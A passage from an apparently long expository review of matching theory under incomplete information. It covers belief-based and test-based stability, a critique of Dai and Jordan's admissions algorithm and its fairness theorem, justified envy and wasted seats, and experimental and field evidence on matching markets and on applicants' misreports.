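Payments can reveal more when better workers gain more from moving to a better firm. A firm can then pick a payment that only workers above a certain quality would accept. Liu and colleagues prove that if this holds, and the partners' joint value also rises more with firm quality when the worker is better, every stable outcome maximizes total value. *Incomplete Information and Matching of Likes* points out that many more outcomes are stable without payments. In that paper's model, where a firm must also be certain of gaining before it will block, almost any matching is stable.

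### Beliefs that respond to a proposal

A firm with a definite belief may act before it is certain. According to *Incomplete Information and Matching of Likes*, Bikhchandani (2017) studied a market without payments in which one side has private information, and used a prior belief to judge blocking. Using a prior can change which outcomes are stable in the three-firm example, although that example involves payments. If firm 4 thinks the worker at firm 5 is more likely to be of type 2 than of type 1, some payment makes poaching her worthwhile on average. If it thinks the two types are equally likely, no payment does, and the outcome is stable. The step-by-step reasoning removes the outcome in both cases.

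Liu objects to fixing beliefs from outside in this way because a deviation itself conveys information. Liu's 2020 approach instead specifies what each participant believes when considering a deviation, and requires that belief to be consistent with the matching everyone observes and with the other party's willingness to deviate.

Liu gives an example with one worker and one firm, who are unmatched and each get 0. Each is good or bad with equal probability and knows only their own type. A good worker gains 1 from matching with either type of firm. A good firm gains 1 from matching with a good worker and loses 2 from matching with a bad one. A bad worker or a bad firm loses 2 from any match.

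If a good firm assigns probability one half to each type of worker, it expects to lose 0.5 and declines, so staying apart is stable under those beliefs. But only a good worker would want this match, so the firm should conclude that a willing worker is good. It then expects to gain 1 and accepts. Liu's weak consistency condition requires beliefs to reflect this inference.

Weak consistency may not be enough when both sides are unsure. Suppose each partner gains 1 from the match if both are good and loses 2 otherwise. If each thinks the other is equally likely to be good or bad, a good worker and a good firm both expect to lose 0.5. Neither is willing to match, so neither can learn from the other's willingness. Yet each could truthfully tell the other that only a good type would propose this match to a good partner. Liu's strong consistency requires such a pair to recognize the opportunity.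 Weak and strong consistency coincide when one side's types are public, as in the model of Liu and colleagues.

Similar reasoning would change P3's view of A1. Once P3 has seen the matching, it knows that its seat is empty. If A1 is willing to move, P3 also knows that she will accept. If P3's beliefs reflect both facts, then N = 0 and π = 1, and P3 has good reason to admit her.

### Testing before deciding

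A firm can also interview a worker before poaching her. *Information-Credible Stability in Matching with Incomplete Information* (October 2025) adds this possibility to a market where everyone knows their own productivity but not their partner's. Before deciding whether to deviate, a pair may take a test of given accuracy at a given cost. They block if their expected joint payoff, after paying for the test and choosing sensibly based on the result, exceeds what they have now.

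Suppose two productive partners create 10 together, a mixed pair creates 6, and two unproductive partners create 2. Each partner is productive with probability one half, so a random pair creates 6 on average. If a firm and a worker now get 7 in total from their current partners, they have no reason to switch to each other without more information. A perfect test lets them switch only when both are productive. They then gain 3 with probability one quarter, so the test is worth 0.75 to them, and they block if it costs less than that.

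If tests are useless or unaffordable, this notion of stability reduces to one based on prior beliefs. If a perfect test is free, it becomes stability under complete information. How much people's ignorance can keep a poor matching stable therefore depends on what it costs them to learn about one another.

The paper wrongly describes the model of Liu and colleagues as one in which both sides are uninformed and judge deviations before they know even their own types.

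### How far the similarity goes

The definitions differ in what people don't know and in when they have to judge a deviation.

| Notion | Who is uninformed | About what | How a possible block is judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Jordan | Colleges | Who will accept | Before replies, at estimated probabilities |
| Liu and colleagues | Firms | Quality of other firms' workers | After matching; the firm must gain in every case it can't rule out |
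| Bikhchandani | One side | The other side's types | On average, under a prior belief |
| Liu | One side or both | Partners' types | After matching, with beliefs that respond to the proposal |
| *Information-Credible Stability* | Both sides | Partners' productivity | On average, after an optional test |

Dai and Jordan are right that their definition resembles that of Liu and colleagues in one respect. Both modify the classical definition by dropping some blocking pairs based on what an uninformed participant would believe, so both allow more outcomes than Gale and Shapley's.

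But a college in Dai and Jordan's model knows what every student is worth to it, whereas a firm in the other model doesn't know this about workers elsewhere. A theorem in Liu's review shows that when all participants know what each possible match is worth to them, whatever the others' private information may be, Liu's belief-based stability coincides with ordinary stability under complete information. The definition of Liu and colleagues also allows no extra stable outcomes in such a market, because a firm doesn't have to guess what it would gain from a worker. If the firm wants a worker and she is willing to come, they block. By that standard P3 and A1 block the outcome in S4, so the similarity fails in the case where Dai and Jordan need it.

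The two definitions also differ on whether a stable outcome should last. Liu and colleagues call an outcome stable if people would expect to see it again the next time the market opens, having already drawn every inference they can from it. The outcome in S4 may not last even a second year, for example if each college uses CDM but expects each student it has approached to respond as she did to its most recent offer, and keeps its old estimates for the rest.

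1. In the first year, P1 enrols A1 and A3, and P3 enrols nobody.
2. P1 learns that A1 accepts, so in the second year it approaches only her. P3 learns that A2 and A3 refuse, so it adds A1 to its list. She prefers P3, and A3, who no longer has an offer from P1, also goes there. Now P3 has two students and P1 has none.
3. In the third year, P3 expects A3 to accept again and approaches only her. P1 expects A1 to refuse and approaches both A1 and A3. Both accept, and the market is back where it started.

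The two colleges then alternate between having an extra student and an empty seat. Real colleges would average over more than one year, which might dampen the swings. But P3 can't keep its original beliefs if it takes its records into account. Each year that A2 and A3 refuse P3, it should expect fewer acceptances, and once the expected number falls below 0.4, A1 becomes acceptable under Dai and Jordan's own condition.

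## No justified envy: what students are owed

In market S4, student A1 attends the college she likes least while her favourite, P3, has an empty seat. Whether this is unfair to her depends on which complaints count.

Economists usually recognize one kind of complaint, called justified envy. A student has justified envy if she prefers another student's college to her own and that college ranks her above the other student. Michel Balinski and Tayfun Sönmez applied this test to student placement in 1999, and Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez applied it to school choice in 2003. Hamdan (2026), in *Very Justified Envy*, says that eliminating justified envy has been the standard approach to fairness since then.

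### Why envy alone is no complaint

If two students both want the only seat at a college, the one who misses out will envy the other. No assignment can prevent this, so envy alone shows only that the seat was scarce. The student who missed out has a complaint if the college ranked her above the student who got the seat.

The strength of that complaint depends on where the ranking comes from. In school choice it is a priority order, based on criteria such as where a child lives, whether a sibling attends the school, or an exam result. A school that ignores these priorities breaks a public rule. In Dai and Jordan's model the ranking is the college's own judgement, v + e. A college that passes over a favourite breaks no outside rule, but it turns down someone it considers the better candidate, because of what it expects her or its rivals to do.

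Echenique, Miralles and Zhang (2019) narrow the test further in *Fairness and efficiency for allocations with participation constraints*. They count envy as justified only if remedying it would violate nobody's participation constraint. Suppose a school has promised a place to a current pupil, and a higher-ranked student wants it. The student's envy isn't justified if giving up the place would leave the pupil with less than he was entitled to.

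Hamdan instead measures how serious a violation is. A student has "very justified" envy if she outranks the other student by more than k places, where k is a tolerance chosen by the market's designer. But a large gap in rank can reflect a small difference in value. In the 60-seat example, the college passed over 100 contested students worth 1.5 each and made offers to 60 uncontested ones worth 1.4 each. However the college breaks ties, its top contested student ranks at least 100 places above anyone who got an offer, but she is worth only 0.1 more.

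### Envy and empty seats

If no college admits anyone, nobody has a place to envy, so the empty matching is envy-free, as *Two-Sided Matching with Resource-Regional Caps* (2025) notes. To rule it out, we also require non-wastefulness, which means that no student prefers a college to her assignment if that college has a free seat and would rather admit her than leave the seat empty.

The two-by-two market, in which each firm's favourite worker prefers the other firm, shows how the requirements differ.

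| Who is hired | Justified envy | Wasted job |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | Yes |
| w1 at f1 only | No | Yes |
| w2 at f2 only | No | Yes |
| w2 at f1 only | Yes, by w1 | Yes |
| w1 at f2 only | Yes, by w2 | Yes |
| w1 at f1, w2 at f2 | No | No |
| w2 at f1, w1 at f2 | No | No |

Five of the seven matchings have no justified envy, but only the last two are stable. According to *Fairness and Non-wastefulness in Matching with Siblings and Initial Enrollments* (2026), which studies families seeking places for several children, an individually rational matching is stable if and only if it is both fair and non-wasteful. In that paper, a family has justified envy if its claim would take a place from someone else; otherwise, it is claiming an unused seat. *Random Matching under Priorities* (2017) shows that no-envy, individual rationality and non-wastefulness are logically independent, so a matching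 can satisfy any two and fail the third.

Giving up non-wastefulness doesn't let colleges enrol more students. Qingyun Wu and Alvin Roth proved in 2018 that if colleges have responsive preferences, no matching without justified envy fills more seats than a stable one. Starting from any matching without justified envy, colleges with free seats can keep making offers to the best students who would come. This process never creates justified envy, and it ends in a stable matching.

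Stability can also fail to guarantee fairness. Romm, Roth and Shorrer (2024) object in *Stability vs. no justified envy* that economists use the two terms almost as synonyms. They extend the definition of justified envy to colleges with arbitrary preferences, feasibility constraints and contracts, and show that a stable outcome can then contain justified envy. Deferred acceptance still avoids justified envy if colleges' choices are substitutable, meaning that a college that would pick a student from a large pool would also pick her from any smaller group within it that includes her.

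A budget constraint can have this effect. Suppose a college has three units of scholarship money and ranks three applicants a, b, c, who need one, three and two units respectively. The college works down its list, taking a, skipping b because it can't afford both, and then taking c. Student b wants to attend and ranks above c, but replacing c with b would bring the total to four units.

*Priority Blockers* (2026) describes a matching that is stable given how schools choose, but in which student b has justified envy under a criterion that ignores whether a swap is feasible. Under a weaker criterion that requires a feasible swap, b's envy is not justified. The college's choices in this example aren't substitutable, because c gets in only if a applies. Without a, the college would have spent all its money on b.

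Colleges in Dai and Jordan's model add up the values of their students and have no constraint except a quota, so this problem doesn't arise. In their market, fairness and stability differ because of empty seats.

### What to compare, and when

A clearinghouse gives each student one assignment, which she can compare with other students' assignments. In a decentralized market, she could compare herself with the students who got offers or with those who enrolled. Suppose applicant A prefers a college to every college that has made her an offer, and it treats her and two other applicants as follows.

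| Student | Score | Fit | Value to the college | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | No |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | Yes |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | Yes |

If we judge envy by offers, A has justified envy as soon as the college makes C an offer. If we judge it by enrolment, she has justified envy only if C accepts, so if C accepts with probability 0.4, A has a 40% chance of justified envy before the replies come in. If we judge it by scores, which may be all she can see, A has no justified envy, because her score is the lowest.

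The offer-based test seems the best of these for a single round of offers. The college denied A the same opportunity whether C accepted its offer or refused it. If C refuses and her seat stays empty, A is no better off, but the enrolment test no longer detects a violation.

Dai and Jordan use an offer-based test in their multi-stage paper. They call it an ex-ante definition and note that an ex-post definition could lead to different results.

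### Could a student prove it?

Only the college sees a student's fit with it, so people who compare scores can also see unfairness where there is none. A student with a score of 0.9 and a fit of 0.2 is worth 1.1 to the college. If the college turns her down for someone with a score of 0.5 and a fit of 0.7, who is worth 1.2, it has followed its ranking. Dai and Jordan acknowledge that students may think it unfair to have classmates with much lower test scores, and that this could damage the college's reputation. They suggest that some applications may need a limit ē on how much fit can count.

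Such a limit would let students prove some complaints. Suppose student A's score is more than ē above student B's. Even if A's fit is zero and B's is the maximum, ē, A is worth more to the college. With ē = 0.3, a student with a score of 0.9 could prove that she outranks anyone with a score below 0.6. She would still have to find out who got offers. Without a limit, fit ranges from 0 to 1, as scores do, so no difference in scores is large enough to prove that one student outranks another.

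Job candidates face a similar problem. Dai and Jordan mention employers who value a candidate highly but don't interview her because they expect her to go elsewhere. She can't know that they would have liked to hire her.

A college could also redefine what it values. If it counts a student's likelihood of enrolling as part of her fit, its new ranking may match its targeted offers exactly, and then no student has justified envy under that ranking. The no-justified-envy test therefore constrains a college only if someone can establish its true ranking independently.

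Outsiders can check for justified envy much more easily where exam results determine priority. In *Matching Mechanisms, Justified Envy, and College Admissions Outcomes*, Kang, Ha and colleagues measured it in Chinese admissions using administrative data on millions of students. They found that it fell when provinces replaced immediate acceptance, which works like Boston's old system, with a hybrid of immediate and deferred acceptance.

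### Theorem 8

Dai and Jordan prove in Theorem 8 of their single-round paper that no student has justified envy under CDM as the number of years of data grows without limit.

1. By Theorem 6, colleges have an incentive to act on their true preferences, so each makes offers according to its true ranking.
2. Suppose a student prefers college P′ to a college P that has made her an offer. Then P′ ranks everyone it has approached above her.
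3. She therefore has no justified envy.

The second step follows from the cutoff alone if we add the assumption that P′ hasn't also made her an offer. If a college makes offers to exactly those students whose value v + e is at least b, then every student it passes over is worth less to it than every student who enrols, since those who enrol all received offers.

This argument works for any b. A college could set b so high that most of its seats stay empty, or so low that it enrolls more students than it can house, without causing this kind of justified envy. The argument uses no data, so the fairness result doesn't depend on the limit of unlimited data.

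Data would matter if they gave colleges a reason to keep following their rankings. Theorem 6, which is meant to show that they do, fails when popularity is uncertain. In the 60-seat example, the college does better by passing over all the contested students than by following its ranking. If its rivals' offers stay the same, 20 of the contested students would have accepted an offer in an unpopular year and 80 in a popular one. All of these students have justified envy toward the uncontested students who got offers. Theorem 8 guarantees fairness only as long as colleges forgo such gains.

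### Two definitions and student A1

The single-round paper states one definition of justified envy but uses another in its proof. Under the stated definition, a student has justified envy if she and some college form a blocking pair. The proof instead compares her with students who received offers, as the multi-stage paper's definition does. The two definitions give different results for A1 in S4.

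A1 prefers both P2 and P3 to P1, where she enrols.

| Test | Justified envy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | No | P2 and P3 approached only students they rank above her |
| Enrolment | No | P2 enrolled someone it ranks above her, and P3 enrolled nobody |
| Blocking pair | Yes | She prefers P3, and P3 prefers her to an empty seat |
| Blocking pair with Dai and Jordan's individual rationality | No | P3 estimates that adding her would cost more than she is worth |

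Dai and Jordan write that stability in their setting also requires individual rationality, and they present this as a difference between stability and the absence of justified envy. If their definition of justified envy therefore omits individual rationality, A1 has justified envy and S4 is a counterexample to Theorem 8. More data wouldn't change this, because the acceptance probabilities in S4 have already converged.

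Adding the condition would remove A1's complaint, but only because P3 wrongly expects other students to fill its seat. The theorem would still be false in general, because CDM can pass over students who satisfy the condition, as it did with student Z in the earlier example.

It is clearer to call A1's complaint one of waste, because the seat was left empty rather than given to a less-preferred student. Bonifacio, Guiñazu and colleagues describe envy-freeness as a weaker form of stability that allows blocks involving a hospital with a vacancy. CDM meets that weaker standard but doesn't ensure that a student can get an empty seat at a college that would benefit from enrolling her.

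Hamdan's formal definition covers both complaints, since a student also has justified envy toward any school she prefers that has an unfilled seat. A1 therefore has justified envy under this definition, and two economists using different definitions could agree on every fact about S4 but disagree about whether it is fair.

The offer-based definition also has a gap. It compares the college a student prefers with another that has made her an offer, so, read literally, it doesn't cover students with no offers, whom targeting may hurt most. In the example from Che and Koh, some students get no offer although everyone with a slightly lower score gets one. The definition should compare the preferred college with the best option the student has, including no college at all. Offers made by a cutoff still satisfy the corrected definition.

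### Three colleges and three students

Dai and Jordan illustrate fairness with a market of three colleges, each with one seat and a penalty of 10. Each cell below gives a student's value to the college, followed by her approximate chance of accepting, calculated as her expected utility in the paper divided by her value.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 (0.26) | 3 (0.66) | 2.5 (1) |
| P2 | 2 (0.34) | 2.5 (0) | 3 (0) |
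| P3 | 2.5 (1) | 2 (1) | 3 (0.35) |
| Student's ranking of colleges | P3, P2, P1 | P3, P1, P2 | P1, P3, P2 |

CDM selects the offers as follows.

1. P1 starts with A2. Adding A3 would raise expected enrolment to 1.66 and cost 6.6 in penalties, more than the 2.5 she is worth, so P1 approaches only A2.
2. P3 starts with A3. Adding A1 would raise expected enrolment to 1.35 and cost 3.5, again more than she is worth, so P3 approaches only A3.
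3. P2 expects A3 and A2 to refuse. It approaches all three students, because their expected acceptances add up to only 0.34.

A2 chooses P1 over P2, A3 chooses P3 over P2, and A1 accepts her only offer, from P2. Dai and Jordan compare this with the greedy action, under which colleges choose students by expected utility. P1 then approaches A3, whose expected utility is 2.5, instead of A2, at 1.99. P3 approaches A1, and P2 again approaches everyone.

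| | CDM | Choosing by expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| P1 enrols | A2, worth 3 | A3, worth 2.5 |
| P2 enrols | A1, worth 2 | A2, worth 2.5 |
| P3 enrols | A3, worth 3 | A1, worth 2.5 |
| Total payoff | 8 | 7.5 |

Under the second rule, A2 ends up at P2, her last choice. She prefers P1, which ranks her above A3 but made its offer to A3. She therefore has justified envy whether we look at offers, enrolment or blocking pairs. She couldn't show this from scores, because all three students have a score of 2 and differ only in fit.

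CDM's matching has no justified envy and no wasted seats, and it is the only stable matching in this market. Treating students fairly also doesn't hurt the colleges here. P1 and P3 get their favourites, and P2 can't attract anyone better than A1, so no college could gain by changing its offers while the others keep theirs.

But the market has only one state, so popularity never varies and the colleges have no reason to prefer students who accept more predictably. The example shows that CDM can do better than choosing by expected utility. It doesn't show how CDM compares with targeting those students when popularity is uncertain, which is when targeting benefits colleges.

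It also falls outside Dai and Jordan's model, where a student's chance of accepting depends only on her score and the college's popularity. Students with the same score should therefore be equally likely to accept. The estimates here differ because the same three students, with fixed preferences, appear in all 2,000 practice rounds.

#### What fairness costs the students

The students might not vote for the fair outcome. Under CDM, each of them gets her second choice. When colleges choose by expected utility, A1 and A3 get their first choices and only A2 does worse than under CDM.

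If A2 and A3 exchange places after CDM, both attend their first choice and A1 stays where she is. But P3 ranks A1 above A2, so A1 now has justified envy. Hamdan recounts a 1982 example from Roth with the same structure, in which the only matching without justified envy leaves two students wanting to trade places.

A1 outranks A2 at P3 by only one place, so a tolerance of k = 1 would permit the exchange. Hamdan proves that small tolerances don't remove the conflict in general. With n students and any k below n − 2, there is a market in which every matching that is efficient for students leaves someone with very justified envy.

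Small tolerances can still help many students. Hamdan changes student-proposing deferred acceptance so that a student can displace another only if she outranks the other by more than k places. In simulated markets with random preferences, more students got their first choice as k rose, and most of the improvement came from the first few increases in k. The simulated students report truthfully, but truth-telling is a dominant strategy for students only when the procedure gives the same results as ordinary deferred acceptance.

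These results treat seats as goods to distribute among students. If colleges' preferences matter too, the exchange between A2 and A3 has another drawback, because it lowers the colleges' total payoff from 8 to 6.5.

### The slope of an unfair cutoff

We can see how targeting creates justified envy by plotting students with score on the horizontal axis and fit on the vertical. Students of equal value lie on a line with a slope of −1. CDM's cutoff is one of these lines, except where it reaches the limits of fit, 0 and 1. Every student on or above the cutoff gets an offer.

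A college that uses the oracle set has a flatter cutoff, because it requires students with higher scores, whom more rivals want, to be worth more. If t(v) is the value it requires at score v, the required fit is t(v) − v and the slope of the cutoff is t′(v) − 1, which is above −1 wherever t rises with the score.

In the earlier example with one rival, the flatter cutoff crosses the line v + e = 1.2 at a score of 0.7 and a fit of 0.5. The college passes over some students with scores above 0.7 who are worth more than 1.2, and makes offers to some with scores below 0.7 who are worth less than 1.2.

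| Score | Fit needed if v + e must be 1.2 | Fit needed under targeting | Students between the two cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.42 | Worth more than 1.2, no offer |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.61 | Worth less than 1.2, offer |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Worth less than 1.2, offer |

Any student in the first row's gap who would rather attend this college has justified envy toward all the students in the other two. A cutoff steeper than −1 would instead be unfair to students with low scores and high fits.

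In the proof of Theorem 9, Dai and Jordan find such pairs of students on either side of a line of equal value. They also claim that the slope of the required fit against the score is always negative, but they prove only that it is above −1. If the chance that a student with both offers prefers this college is 0.1 in an unpopular year and 0.9 in a popular one, instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the required fit rises slightly with the score once the score exceeds about 0.94. In that range, a student with a higher test score needs a better essay to be admitted.

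A single applicant can't see the slope, but an auditor with the college's complete records might be able to infer it. If fits are evenly spread at every score, a college that follows its ranking with a cutoff of 1.2 makes offers to 30% of students with a score of 0.5 and 70% of those with a score of 0.9. Under targeting, the figures are 39% and 58%. The auditor would have to know how fits are distributed, because otherwise the college could reply that applicants with lower scores had written better essays.

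## What experiments and admissions data show

An auditor can't tell whether a college passed over its favourites without knowing who they were, and researchers have the same problem in any real market. In a laboratory, they can set preferences by paying each participant a known amount for each possible partner. In real markets, they can look for choices where nearly everyone's preference is obvious, such as the same university place with or without a scholarship.

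### Free offers and known preferences

Matching theory assumes that people who are free to form blocking pairs will keep doing so until none are left. Echenique, Robinson-Cortés and Yariv (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Matching*, tested this with students at UCLA. Their main markets had eight people on each side, and everyone could see all payoffs. Participants could make offers to anyone on the other side, one at a time, and the recipient had ten seconds to answer. A match lasted until one partner formed another, and the market closed after 30 seconds without an offer.

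A market like this could go on forever. In the two-by-two market, for example, f1 might have hired w1 while f2 and w2 are free.

1. Worker w1 prefers f2 and moves there.
2. Firm f2 prefers w2, who is free, and replaces w1 with her.
3. Worker w2 prefers f1, which is now free, and moves there.
4. Firm f1 prefers w1, who is free again, and replaces w2 with her.

Each move benefits both people who make it, but together the moves return the market to where it started. The participants mostly avoided such cycles. They reached their final matching in under two minutes on average, and that matching was stable in 75 of the 85 main markets. In another 43 markets, only one side could make offers, as in college admissions.

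| Possible stable partners | Stable outcomes, both sides make offers | Stable outcomes, one side makes offers |
|---|---|---|
| One each | 27 of 30 | 7 of 9 |
| Two for most participants | 33 of 35 | 14 of 19 |
| Three each | 15 of 20 | 5 of 15 |

When only one side could make offers, 60% of outcomes were stable, compared with 88% when both sides could. In markets where most people had two stable partners, the proposing side usually got the matching it would have had under deferred acceptance. But where everyone had three, four of the five stable outcomes matched each participant with the middle one, as did 12 of the 15 stable outcomes when both sides could make offers.

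Participants made more offers to people they liked, but they also considered how much the other person would gain from the match. They therefore took the chance of acceptance into account, even though a refusal delayed them by only a few seconds and they kept their current partner in the meantime. This is some evidence against assuming that people make offers strictly in order of preference whenever it is safe. It is weaker evidence about how a college with one round to fill its class would behave, because the participants could correct their mistakes and knew everyone's preferences.

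### Payments and private information

In *Paying to Match*, Agranov, Dianat and colleagues (2026) let partners bargain over money and varied what participants knew. The 192 participants played in markets with three people on each side, one each of low, medium and high type. Each pair created a surplus, in tokens worth ten cents, and participants proposed how to divide it when they made an offer. As in the previous experiment, matches were tentative until activity stopped.

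| Pair | Surplus in a supermodular market | Surplus in a submodular market |
|---|---|---|
| Low and low | 8 | 8 |
| Low and medium | 16 | 32 |
| Low and high | 24 | 56 |
| Medium and medium | 32 | 48 |
| Medium and high | 48 | 64 |
| High and high | 72 | 72 |

In the supermodular market, a better partner adds more to a high type's surplus than to a low type's, so total surplus is largest, at 112, when each participant matches with a partner of the same type. In the submodular market, a better partner adds more to a low type's surplus, so the total is largest, at 160, when each high type matches with a low type.

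The submodular matching is harder to sustain than the supermodular one. If each high type splits 56 tokens equally with a low type, each high type gets 28. The two high types could create 72 tokens together, so they would leave their partners for each other. To prevent this, they must receive a combined total of at least 72 of the 112 tokens that their pairs create. In the supermodular market, no pair can do better by switching when partners split their tokens equally.

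With complete information, participants saw the whole table of surpluses. With incomplete information, they knew which three surpluses they could create, but they didn't learn which partner would create each one until they formed a match. Each of the four treatments had 80 markets.

| Market | Information | Largest total surplus | Stable | Stable within 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermodular | Complete | 94% | 78% | 93% |
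| Supermodular | Incomplete | 84% | 54% | 78% |
| Submodular | Complete | 73% | 14% | 58% |
| Submodular | Incomplete | 39% | 3% | 19% |

The last column counts outcomes in which the right people matched and no pair could gain more than 50 cents by leaving. Many of the unstable outcomes were therefore close to stable, but most submodular markets with incomplete information failed to meet even this looser standard.

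Lack of information at the end of the market can't explain this. By then, in about nine markets out of ten, everyone on at least one side had matched with enough people to know what each partner was worth to them. Every pair therefore included an informed person, which is enough to spot any profitable deviation. Agranov and colleagues suggest that participants stopped searching once their payoff reached a target. The results are also consistent with participants ignoring much of what they had learned and expecting the worst of a new partner. Either way, the evidence counts against the assumption that people draw every available inference before a market settles, which Liu and colleagues make in their theory of stability.

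Private information does not always have this effect. Agranov and colleagues report that in a 2020 experiment by Joana Pais, Ágnes Pintér and Róbert Veszteg, which had no payments between partners, private information led to more offers but did not make outcomes less stable or efficient. But Echenique and colleagues report that enough friction, such as a cost for each offer, made stability hard to reach in the same experiment.

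None of these experiments combined uncertainty about colleges' popularity with a single round of offers, so they don't show whether participants would discover strategic targeting or benefit from it.

### Misreports where truth is safe

Applicants face a much simpler decision in a clearinghouse that uses applicant-proposing deferred acceptance, because reporting their true ranking is a dominant strategy. Graduate psychology programmes in Israel adopted such a system in 2014. Some programmes offer the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two options separately. An applicant can therefore rank programme A with a scholarship first, programme B second and A without a scholarship third.

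Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, used this feature to detect misreports. The scholarships were prestigious and unconditional, and no programme or other applicant could see the lists. The researchers therefore counted it as a clear misreport when an applicant listed the unfunded place but left out the funded one or ranked it lower.

Of 672 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded places, 130 (19.3%) contained a clear misreport. Among the 289 lists that covered several such programmes, 24 ranked the funded place higher at one programme but not at another. A few applicants might have had a private reason to refuse a scholarship, but a general dislike of scholarships would not explain these 24 lists.

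The applicants were well educated, and the organizers had told them repeatedly that a false list could only hurt them. When Hassidim and colleagues later surveyed applicants by telephone, only 29 of the 53 respondents who had made a clear misreport acknowledged it, so surveys may understate misreporting. The test for clear misreports also can't detect an applicant who ranks two different programmes in the wrong order.

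In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2021), Hassidim and colleagues corrected the 130 lists and recalculated the results to see how many applicants had missed out on a scholarship because of their mistakes. Three applicants gained a scholarship when the funded place was moved just above the unfunded one, and ten did when it was moved to the top of the list. So between 2% and 8% of the clear misreports deprived the applicant of a scholarship.

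Hungary's college admissions provide a much larger sample, with about 100,000 applicants a year. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018), in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, explain that applicants rank places with and without a tuition waiver separately. Fees depend on the number of programmes listed, so adding the waiver option for a programme already on the list costs nothing. One of their example lists reads:

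1. Biology, without a waiver
2. Applied economics, without a waiver
3. Biology, with a waiver
4. Mathematics, with a waiver

This applicant ranks the paid biology place above the free one and leaves out the waiver for applied economics. She would pay for biology even if her grades were good enough for a free place.

In *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found that 11% of applicants gave up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices affected the result, costing the applicant $6,600 on average. Between 1.4% and 2.1% of all applicants therefore lost money through a clear mistake. Their mistakes freed waivers for other people, some of whom would not otherwise have gone to college.

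#### Why people leave out what they want

Applicants make these mistakes more often when they have little chance of success. In Israel, those whom no programme found acceptable were about twice as likely to submit a clear misreport. Two further pieces of evidence suggest that low expectations contribute to the mistakes, even if such applicants also understand the system less well.

In 2012 the Hungarian government sharply cut the number of waivers in business and economics, law and the social sciences, while most other fields kept theirs. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018) report that clear mistakes in applications to the affected fields more than quadrupled. They also compared programmes within the same applicant's pre-reform list and found more mistakes where waivers were harder to get. They published this work as *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (2024).

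Hassidim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a laboratory experiment by Shengwu Li. Four people ranked four cash prizes, and a computer used their rankings to assign the prizes in order of a random priority score between 1 and 10. Ranking the prizes by value was a dominant strategy, but 29% of the submitted rankings departed from that order. The same person was about 37 percentage points more likely to misreport with a score of 1 than with a score of 10. Because the scores were random, ability can't explain the difference.

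These applicants skip favourites they don't expect to get, much as a committee with few interview slots can sensibly pass over a candidate it doesn't expect to hire. Under deferred acceptance, however, a rejection doesn't reduce an applicant's chances elsewhere. Some applicants seem to carry over a habit from markets where trying for a favourite means giving up other chances.

This is evidence that a proof that truth-telling is a dominant strategy doesn't guarantee truthful behaviour. It is weaker evidence about colleges, which make such decisions every year and can employ specialists. Colleges that depart from their rankings may do so because they benefit from it.

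### Stable outcomes from untruthful lists

Many false lists do no harm. Suppose a student with an exam score of 80 prefers school A to B and B to C, and the lowest scores admitted to the three schools this year are 90, 75 and 60, respectively. If she leaves A off her list, she still gets B, the best school she could have attended. If she leaves B off instead, she gets C and has justified envy towards any student at B with a score below 80.

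Fack, Grenet and He (2015), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, used this distinction to study 1,590 students applying to 11 high schools in southern Paris. They compared two assumptions about the data:

- Truth-telling: students rank schools in their true order and leave out only schools they like less than those they list.
- Stability: each student attends her favourite among the schools whose admission cutoff she met, whatever else she listed.

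If students are truthful, preference estimates that assume truth-telling should agree with those that assume stability, apart from sampling error. Fack and colleagues strongly rejected truth-telling. They then tested stability against the weaker assumption that students rank the schools they list in their true order of preference, and did not reject stability.

Hassidim and colleagues point out that the Paris procedure differs from ordinary deferred acceptance and is not strategy-proof. A false list may therefore have been a good choice, and the rejection of truth-telling is not evidence that Parisian students made mistakes. Fack and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect that nearly every student got her favourite available school, although the failure to reject stability does not prove that all of them did. If the number of students and seats grows while the number of schools stays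 fixed, the share of students who miss their favourite available school tends to zero in equilibrium, because admission cutoffs become easier to predict and students leave out only schools they could not have attended.

Che, Hahm and He (2024) report in *Leveraging Uncertainties to Infer Preferences* that Georgy Artemov, Yeon-Koo Che and YingHua He found mistakes in Australian college admissions like those in Israel and Hungary. Most of the mistakes documented in this literature do not affect the applicant's result, because they involve schools she could not get into, but a significant minority of applicants make mistakes that change their result.

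Cutoffs are harder to predict when a lottery breaks ties or students apply before they know their exam scores. In the example, if A's cutoff might fall to 78, leaving A off the list is no longer harmless. Che and colleagues argue that students will then take more care over A, so their lists reveal more about what they want.

Treating false lists as truthful can mislead policymakers. Che and colleagues studied proposals to reduce segregation in the high schools of Staten Island, New York, by removing some admission priorities. An analysis that assumed the lists were truthful predicted half as large a reduction in one measure of the racial gap as their own method did, because it interpreted students' low expectations of getting into a school as a lack of interest in it.

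Colleges that make offers can also depart harmlessly from their rankings by leaving out students who are certain to refuse. A college loses nothing by leaving out such a student, and the two never form a blocking pair. With strategic targeting, however, many of the contested students a college passes over would have come, so the Paris result is no reason to expect a stable outcome.

### Measuring envy in China

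Fack and colleagues used students' lists and results to infer their preferences. Kang and colleagues instead assumed that Chinese students broadly agree about which universities are best. They grouped the leading universities by admission cutoff and allowed students' preferences to differ only among universities in the same group. A student then has justified envy if someone with a lower exam score attends a university in a higher group.

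Between 2005 and 2011, many Chinese provinces replaced immediate acceptance with the parallel mechanism. Students list several universities in each band of choices. Within a band, the procedure works like deferred acceptance, so a student whose first choice rejects her can still compete equally for her second. Assignments in each band become final before the next band begins.

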